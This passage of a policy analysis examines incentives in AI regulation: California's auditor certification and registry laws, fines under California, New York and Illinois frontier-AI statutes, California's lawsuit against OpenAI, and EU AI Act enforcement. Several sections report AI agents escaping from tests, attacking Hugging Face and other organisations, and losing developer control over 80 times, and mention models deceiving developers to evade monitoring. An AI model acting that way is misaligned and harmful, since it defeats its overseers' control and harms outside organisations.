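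A rebuttable presumption can do better. Courts would presume that a certified developer had been careful enough, but a victim could overturn the presumption with evidence to the contrary. Suppose victims succeed half the time if the developer skipped the extra safeguard and never if the developer used it. Stopping at the standard then costs the developer $40 million on average, while going further costs $35 million and leaves it $10 million better off than without certification. This works because the developer loses protection only when it has been careless. However, courts must be able to recognise a missing safeguard, which is difficult when the technology is new and the developer holds most of the evidence.

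Legal protection also attracts the wrong developers, because it appeals most to those that already had good reason to be careful. A start-up that can pay at most $100 million, for example, expects to pay only $10 million in damages if it takes no precautions. Full protection is therefore worth at most $10 million to it, but meeting the standard would cost $20 million, so it won't seek certification unless that also brings in extra customers.

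### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in California on 21 February 2025. An early version would have let private bodies known as MROs certify AI systems. LegiPlex's bill summary, *California Senate Bill SB813*, describes a legal presumption that might protect developers sued over a certified model. The non-profit Fathom sponsored the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his framework in April 2025.

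The January 2026 version proposed a state commission to oversee private assessors, now called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The bill passed the Senate that month. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a later version kept the commission and also let auditors assess models against an "advanced safety standard". MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reported that McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced in June that they would amend SB 813 and AB 1405, Bauer-Kahan's bill on AI auditors, to work together. The Senate accepted the final text of SB 813 by 37 votes to 0 on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills on 9 September.

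Under the signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reprints, California's Government Operations Agency will approve the organisations that assess AI models. The text contains no commission, advanced standard or presumption, and it doesn't create a certificate for the models themselves.

An applicant can be a company, a non-profit, a university or an individual. It must show expertise in assessing AI risks, employ qualified staff, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the assessed company's control. It proposes its own benchmarks and methods. A developer may pay an IVO at reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

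Developers do not have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to release a model. An audit brings one modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from the model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. American courts already tend to treat compliance with safety regulations as evidence of care but not as a complete defence, so the clause may change little.

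An audit could even count against the developer, because the clause doesn't limit its use to the defence. A victim's lawyers could cite a report describing a weakness that the developer never fixed. For a developer that expects a bad report, h − h′ may be negative. This risk gives careful developers more reason to volunteer than careless ones, much as Fryer's audited track does, but it also deters the developers that most need an audit.

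Whether a developer opts in now depends mainly on customers. Suppose an $8 million audit would reduce a developer's expected liability of $60 million by 5%, or $3 million. Extra or quicker sales would have to bring in at least $5 million for the audit to be worthwhile. As with safety above the minimum, customers have little reason to pay for safeguards that protect only other people.

California's weak shield leaves developers little incentive to take part, but it avoids Shavell's problem. A developer with an audit remains liable, so it still has reason to go beyond the standard.

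### The auditor registry

AB 1405 regulates the auditors directly. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a covered AI audit, meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Mondaq lists the main conditions. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. Each report must describe the audit's results and limitations, the remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general.

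Critics thought the state was moving too early. A witness for the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that there are no objective standards for judging AI auditors, and that a registry without such standards would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that both bills would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

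The Chamber has the stronger point, because registration shows that an auditor is independent on paper, not that its tests can find a dangerous capability. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the agency to set criteria for expertise, but only for auditors that seek the higher status of an IVO. The bill also partly addresses the Business Software Alliance's objection, since the agency must align its criteria with existing auditing standards where practicable and accept audits that companies have already commissioned under substantially similar requirements.

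Among supporters, the chief executive of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to financial ones, saying that businesses would not work without audited accounts. Bauer-Kahan, in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, said that industry should not "grade its own homework". OpenAI also supported both bills. Its support is weak evidence that the laws will make AI safer, because neither law requires OpenAI to do anything. However, OpenAI also called for mandatory national requirements.

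Newsom sped up the work nine days after signing. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028, and to open the auditor registry by 1 December 2027. Until then, developers have no state-approved IVO to hire.

### Why certifiers may be lenient

If every approved certifier offers the same legal benefit, a developer has reason to choose the cheapest and most lenient one. In the earlier example, a certifier that required the extra safeguard would cost a fully protected developer $15 million more than one that did not. The stricter certifier would attract business only if the developer's customers knew about the difference and cared about it.

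SB 813's ban on payment by result doesn't remove this pressure, because a certifier that fails a developer may lose that developer's future business. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Evaluators can also depend on developers for resources. METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate the role of OpenAI's agents in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (The Next Web, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). This doesn't show that METR softened its findings, but OpenAI could have refused to supply the credits.

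The state can threaten to withdraw a lenient certifier's licence. Suppose a certifier has n clients and expects to earn F from each. If it fails a client, it loses F. If it passes a client that should have failed, there is a probability q that the state finds out and takes away its licence, which costs it nF. Strictness pays when:

q × nF ≥ F, or q ≥ 1/n

A certifier with 20 clients will be strict if the state catches at least 5% of lenient decisions, but one with two clients will be strict only if the state catches at least half. Frontier AI has few developers, so the competition among certifiers that Hadfield, Clark and Ball all want would leave each certifier with few clients. An accountancy firm with many other clients might have more to lose, if a scandal over AI damaged the rest of its business.

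SB 813 directs the agency to develop procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's status, and to consider conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and doubts about competence. The weak point is detecting these problems, because IVOs must send the state annual reports on their methods, funding and governance, but the law doesn't require them to submit their findings about individual models. The state may therefore learn of a lenient audit only after something goes wrong.

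Assigning auditors addresses the problem more directly. If the state chooses the certifier, failing a developer doesn't lose the certifier any business, so even a small risk of losing its licence is enough to deter lax certification. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that tested a similar reform with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Previously, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually above it. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, checked some of their readings and rewarded accuracy. Auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. Because the reform changed several things at once,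 the experiment doesn't show how much assignment would achieve alone. The comparison with AI is also limited because emissions are far easier to measure than a model's ability to help an attacker.

Assignment has a drawback for regulatory markets in particular. If developers cannot choose their regulator, private regulators no longer compete for them, and the state has to find another way to reward better methods.

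### Paying certifiers to be vigilant

*Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, argues against paying private regulators such as certifiers a bounty for each violation they find. It models regulatory markets using evolutionary game theory, in which companies and private regulators gradually adopt whichever strategies give the highest payoffs. In the model, bounties can easily fail because companies learn to adjust their behaviour to how closely their regulator checks. The paper instead recommends "vigilant incentives", under which the government always rewards a private regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected.

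In a hypothetical example, a thorough certifier spends $1 million more per audit than a cursory one and would catch 90% of unsafe developers, compared with 30% for the cursory one. Developers know which certifier is thorough, so they behave safely under that one and unsafely under the other.

With a bounty of $10 million, the thorough certifier finds no violations, so it earns nothing and loses $1 million in extra costs. The cursory one earns $3 million on average because its laxity leaves violations for it to find. Suppose the government instead pays every certifier $10 million but withholds the money when it discovers a missed violation, and that it discovers half of them. The thorough certifier keeps $9 million after its extra costs. The cursory one misses 70% of violations and loses its payment for half of those, so it keeps $6.5 million on average.

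At this level of reward, thoroughness pays only if the government discovers at least one in seven of the violations that certifiers miss. The government therefore needs information from sources other than the certifiers, such as incident reports, whistleblowers or its own spot checks. The incentive also weakens if developers behave safely whoever audits them, because a cursory certifier then has no violations to miss. This matters less while developers continue to behave safely, but certifiers may let their skills decline in the meantime.

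### From opting in to compulsory verification

In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended replacing much of the voluntary system. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a plan in which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the agency's report, and its recommendations closely resemble her proposal for regulatory markets. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into tests and send regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke a verifier's licence, and the agency suggests considering whether officials should assign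 verifiers to developers.

These recommendations have no legal force, and legislators could not introduce bills to enact them before 7 December. One is a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, which would fund CalCompute, a public computing service. In a voluntary scheme, the surcharge would raise c and discourage developers from opting in. The surcharge would matter less where verification is compulsory, as audits are in Illinois, because a developer could avoid it only by giving up the market.

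If participation is compulsory, the state also no longer has to offer legal protection to attract developers. It could require every developer in the earlier example to meet the $20 million standard and leave them all liable for harm. The developer that can pay for the full $1 billion would still add the extra safeguard, while the start-up that can pay only $100 million would have to meet the standard instead of taking no precautions. Shavell likewise concluded in a second 1984 paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, that a government using both liability and regulation can set the standard lower than it would with regulation alone, because liability leads the riskier companies to exceed it.

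## Fines under state law in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois already have compulsory rules for frontier developers, backed by fines. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

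These laws require companies to publish information, report serious incidents and, if they are large enough, write their own safety rules and follow them. None of the laws sets a safety score that a model must reach before release.

### Whom the laws cover and what they require

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

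Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control.

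Large developers must also write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework covers ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments in each model's report. They must also regularly send summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use to the state.

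| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Content of the framework | How the company "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How it "approaches" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
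| Penalty for operating without a filed disclosure statement | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
| Maximum fine for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Who can sue for that fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Neither California nor New York has an equivalent of the Illinois audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

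The fines for the main duties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to report incidents too, but none of the three laws sets a fine for not doing so.

Legislators in California and New York cut the maximum fines by 90%. The maximum under California's SB 53 fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York had originally set maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and its amendment reduced them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

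Federal action does not appear to have displaced any of these laws. President Trump's executive order on state AI laws does not override them by itself, and challenging them would require further action by agencies or courts, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Illinois governor JB Pritzker told reporters when he signed SB 315 that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation (Daily Herald). The agreement on responsible development that major AI companies later signed with the White House is nonbinding (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

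The three states allow federal rules to replace some or all of their own, though. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and New York can let developers comply with an equally strict federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state rule, although New York still requires copies of the reports, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In Illinois, a federal regime could replace the whole act, but only if it also requires independent audits.

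### When a fine deters a violation

In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a choice that depends on expected gains and losses. Write g for what a developer gains from a violation, F for the fine, and q for the chance that the state discovers the violation and imposes the fine. A developer that considers only its average gain follows the rule if:

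qF > g

The fine F therefore has to exceed g/q, where g is everything that the violation saves or earns and q is the probability that the state punishes it. If a violation is worth $10 million and the state punishes one in five, the fine must be more than $50 million. This is the same incentive constraint as before, with the expected penalty written as qF.

Doubling the fine deters such a developer as much as doubling the chance of punishment. But raising the fine costs the state little, while catching more violations means paying for more investigators. By Becker's argument, fines should therefore be large for violations that the state rarely catches. In practice, a company cannot pay more than it has, and the state will sometimes mistakenly fine a company that followed the rule.

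### The range of workable fines

To allow for such mistakes, let q₁ be the chance of a fine for a developer that breaks the rule and q₀ the chance for one that follows it. Let S be what a compliant developer gains over its outside option before any fine, or v − p − w in the earlier notation. It then expects S − q₀F if it complies and S + g − q₁F if it cheats. As long as the state fines cheats more often than honest developers, this gives two limits:

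- Complying is better than cheating if F > g/(q₁ − q₀)
- Complying is better than staying out if F < S/q₀

If the fine is too low, developers cheat. If it is too high, the risk of a wrongful fine drives honest developers away.

In August 2026, a self-described non-specialist posted a simple model of this kind online, intended for an international agreement. In its example, a developer gains 0.45 by cheating, and honest participation is worth 0.28. A developer that cheats has a 50% chance of being fined, and an honest one has a 6% chance. The fine must therefore be above 0.45/0.44, or 1.02, to deter cheating, and below 0.28/0.06, or 4.67, to keep honest participation worthwhile. The inputs are invented and the model covers one developer making one decision, so these bounds can't be used to set a real fine.

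The example shows how much accuracy matters. If the chance of catching a cheat fell to 25%, the lower bound on the fine would rise to 2.37. If honest developers instead faced a 20% chance of a wrongful fine, the fine would have to be above 1.5 and below 1.4, so no fine would work.

The fines in all three states are far below any plausible upper bound, meaning the fine that would make an honest developer leave. Suppose a developer gains $300 million a year from doing business in a state and has a 6% chance of being wrongly fined. The fine would have to reach $5 billion before leaving the state became the better choice. Legislators worried about driving away honest companies could have kept the original fines of $10 million and $30 million.

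### A million dollars beside deployment value

OpenAI's finance chief said the company's annual revenue rate for 2025 was more than $20 billion. At $20 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes and $3 million about every 79 minutes.

Revenue is not profit, however, since much of it pays for computing power and staff. A fine also doesn't have to be large compared with a company's whole income. It has to be large compared with the gain from the particular violation, and that gain varies enormously from one duty to another. At the $3 billion a year assumed earlier for Google's model, each week of earlier release is worth about $58 million. With assumed figures for the other gains and for the chance of a fine, the fine would have to exceed:

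| Violation | Gain | Chance of a fine | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model without the required report | $100,000 | 90% | $111,000 |
| Skipping the annual audit in Illinois | $5 million | 100% | $5 million |
| Skipping a week of safety tests promised in the framework | $58 million | 20% | $288 million |

The existing fines are easily large enough to make companies publish their reports. Anyone can see when a report is missing, and writing one costs little.

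If a company skipped promised tests, a $1 million fine would be less than the value of releasing three hours early, even if the attorney general were certain to find out. The combined fines from all three states would not change this much. From 2028, one broken promise could cost a company up to $3 million in total if it was the first violation in each state, and up to $7 million if it was a later one.

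It is less clear that the fines make the audit worthwhile. If the audit really cost $5 million, including staff time, a developer could save money by skipping it and paying the maximum fine of $1 million in the first year and $3 million in each later year. The Illinois General Assembly made it a violation to skip the audit and also to fail to publish a required document. If a court counted the missing audit and the missing audit report separately, the maximum would rise to $6 million in later years, more than the audit would cost.

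The laws leave open how to count violations, and this could matter more than the amount of each fine. A company that skipped promised tests on ten models might have committed one violation or ten. Fines for ten violations could reach $10 million in California and $28 million in New York.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Developers can also be sued under state laws that are not specific to frontier AI. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents involving its agents. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

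California's suit against OpenAI makes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The remedies the article lists do not include a fine under SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, so nobody has had to pay a fine under those either.

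SB 53's definitions may partly explain why the state turned to older laws. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and no injuries have been reported from the Hugging Face attack. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. According to the California State Assembly analysis, changes to the bill narrowed some incident categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The duty of developers to follow their own frameworks has no such limit, so SB 53 might still apply to the same events.

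Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would come to $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement as a violation.

The larger threat is that Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Giving up the profit removes g, however large. On its own, though, this deters a violation only if the state is certain to win, because a company that keeps its profit half the time still comes out ahead on average. The court would have to add a penalty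 of at least g(1 − q)/q, which equals g when q is 50%. It would also have to estimate how much OpenAI earned by testing models carelessly, which is much harder than calculating the profit from an illegal sale.

No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT.

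### The case for small fines

Small fines may be enough for duties that cost little to meet, such as publishing safety information, because g is close to zero for them. The California and New York legislatures both found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A company can also include the required information in its system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model, instead of writing a separate report.

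A violation can also cost a company far more than the fine. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns of lost goodwill among users. If a proven violation led customers to withdraw 1% of $3 billion in business, the company would lose $30 million. A company that publishes a framework also makes a public promise that prosecutors can use against it under other laws. All three AI laws leave the remedies under those other laws intact.

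Modest fines also limit the damage from mistaken enforcement while state officials are still learning about the technology. In November 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office was planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

These arguments are convincing for duties to publish but weaker for violations that a company can hide. Lost business and lawsuits deter a company only if someone finds out, so the same probability q reduces their effect.

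Lawsuits can discourage honest reporting. NPR reports that California drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures for its complaint, and that the figure of 80 is higher than the company had disclosed publicly. Other developers may conclude that candid disclosure increases their legal risk.

For example, suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lawsuits and lost business. If it stays silent, there is a 25% chance that the incident comes to light, in which case it loses the same $20 million and pays a $1 million fine. Silence costs $5.25 million on average, so the developer doesn't report. The fine would have to be above $60 million to change this. If the chance of discovery were 80%, a fine above $5 million would be enough.

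Whistleblowers are probably the least expensive way to raise that chance. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against employees who work on these risks and report serious dangers or violations. Large developers in both states must also set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. In California, employees can sue over retaliation themselves without waiting for the attorney general.

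### Promises that companies write for themselves

The duty to comply with one's own framework can turn a voluntary promise into a legal obligation. This makes it look like the strictest part of these laws, but its strictness depends on how the company words the promise. A company that commits to a week of outside testing before every release violates the duty if it skips the tests. If it commits only to "appropriate testing", the attorney general will have a hard time proving a violation.

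Larger fines would make this worse. Suppose a company is deciding whether to promise the week of testing. The promise would attract customers worth $2 million in profit. There is a 30% chance that a rival's launch will tempt the company to skip the tests, which would gain it $58 million. If it skips them, it has a 50% chance of being fined.

With a $1 million fine, the promise costs the company only $150,000 on average, so it makes the promise and breaks it when a rival launches. With a $200 million fine, the company would keep the promise, which would cost it $58 million whenever a rival launched, or $17.4 million on average. That is much more than the $2 million it would gain, so it writes a vague statement instead.

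Under either fine, the company skips the tests when a rival launches. The small fine may even lead to more testing overall than the large one, because the company would still have a specific promise to keep in the 70% of cases where it has no incentive to break it. To get the tests done every time, a state would need to require them directly and set a fine large enough to enforce the requirement.

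All three laws also let a company rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company under pressure could apparently drop a testing commitment, release its model and publish its justification a few weeks later. This makes specific promises less risky to write but also less reliable. The main drawback for the company is having to explain the change in public, which might be embarrassing if it had advertised its original commitment.

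New York has done the most to discourage vagueness. Its law requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, so the attorney general can argue that an evasive framework does not comply. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, can also issue rules requiring more reporting. But a framework can be detailed without setting a demanding standard. For example, a company could describe at length a process that ends with its chief executive deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

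The Illinois audits will make it harder for a company to hide a broken promise, but they don't determine what it promises. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements, and a company with a vague framework will find it easier to pass.

### Developers just below $500 million

A company with $499 million in revenue can train the same model as one with $501 million without having to write a framework, pay for an Illinois audit or risk any of the fines for the main duties. In principle, this gives a company near the $500 million threshold a reason to stay below it. If the extra duties cost $5 million a year and the company keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, it would give up as much as $25 million in sales to avoid them.

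Frontier AI companies usually grow too fast for this to be worthwhile. The bigger gap comes from judging a company's size by its previous year's revenue. A start-up that earned $50 million in 2026 and earns $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. Illinois would then give it another 90 days before the audit duty began.

Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory that has trained a powerful model but keeps it for internal use may have almost no sales. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large company from moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But if a large technology company invests billions in a start-up without controlling it, the two aren't affiliates and the investor's revenue isn't counted.

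New York originally defined a large developer by computing power, which is more closely related than revenue to what a model can do. The amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, which has the advantage of sparing companies that could not easily afford the duties. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller developers may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that it might then need further legislation.

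The fixed maximum fine also weighs most heavily on the smallest companies it covers. One million dollars is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.005% for one that earns $20 billion. A fine of 0.2% of revenue would cost the larger company $40 million. The European Union ties its maximum fines to turnover.

California cannot adjust its thresholds quickly. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

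## The European Union's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires much the same documentation, risk assessments and incident reports from developers as the state laws, but its fines are far larger. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. A fine that large can make compliance the better choice, but it also affects whether a company chooses to sell in Europe at all.

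### What the Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep certain documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

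The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable models, which could do large-scale harm. It presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The Commission can designate other models based on criteria such as number of users or access to tools. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission's AI Office, assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

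The Act partly exempts open-source models, but not those that pose systemic risk. In October 2026, Meta released the weights of its Muse Spark Open model while keeping its stronger Muse Wonder model closed. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the exemption rewards this split. It is hard to tell whether the exemption influenced Meta, since a company already has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed.

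### Enforcement so far

The Commission can demand information, run its own tests on a model and order a provider to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for intentional or negligent violations, for misleading answers and for refusing access to a model. The provider can respond to the preliminary findings before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

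The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably the better one because he is a lawyer who represents providers. Some requests went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the Office.

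In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission had not yet penalised either company.

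The companies may have a legal defence, because some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. If the courts reject the official's reading, the expected penalty under the Act for careless testing before release could be close to zero, however high the maximum fine.

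The chance of detection also matters. Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. In an open letter, civil society groups complained that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, and the AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel. Both should help with detection.

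Large fines can compensate for a low chance of detection. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to report an incident, the fine had to exceed $60 million if the chance of discovery was 25%. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue is ten times that.

### What signing the code brings

The Act does not specify exactly how a provider should meet its duties. The Commission therefore had independent experts write a code of practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk. It commits them to maintaining a safety framework, identifying systemic risks, working out how those risks could lead to harm, and protecting their models from theft.

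Providers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. Those that sign can show that they comply by following the code, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says this will reduce their paperwork and give them more legal certainty. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) calls this arrangement a presumption of compliance, which is stronger than the Commission's own wording.

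A provider that does not sign the code has to show compliance in some other way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's own measures with those in the code, so the code serves as a benchmark even for companies that reject it. The *General FAQ* also warns that these providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

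Signing the code may also reduce a company's fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount, but doesn't mention a discount. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that signed the code and then ignored it might get no reduction.

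The cost of signing is whatever the code requires beyond the provider's cheapest lawful alternative. Call this extra cost s. Let d be the cost of the gap analysis and additional requests that a signatory avoids, and let E₀ and E₁ be the expected penalties without and with a signature. A provider gains by signing if:

d + E₀ − E₁ > s

Suppose s is $10 million and d is $4 million. A company with $20 billion in revenue faces a 2% chance of a $300 million fine, which signing would reduce to $200 million. Signing lowers its expected penalty from $6 million to $4 million. Adding d to that $2 million reduction gives a total benefit of $6 million, which is less than s, so signing isn't worthwhile. If the company had five times the revenue and its fines grew in proportion, the benefit would be $14 million, which is more than s. The benefit of a smaller fine grows with revenue, whereas much of the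 work the code requires costs about the same for any company with a frontier model.

A company can also withdraw its signature at any time, and the AI Office promised to treat early signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to carry out the measures. This flexibility makes signing less risky, but it also makes a signature weaker evidence of how the company will act later.

### Who signed

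The Commission currently lists 21 companies as full signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google signed despite saying it was worried about the effect of Europe's AI rules on innovation. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said at the time that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions went too far. It therefore has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

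Meta refused to sign any of the code. It objected that the code would hold back innovation and said Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, also argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

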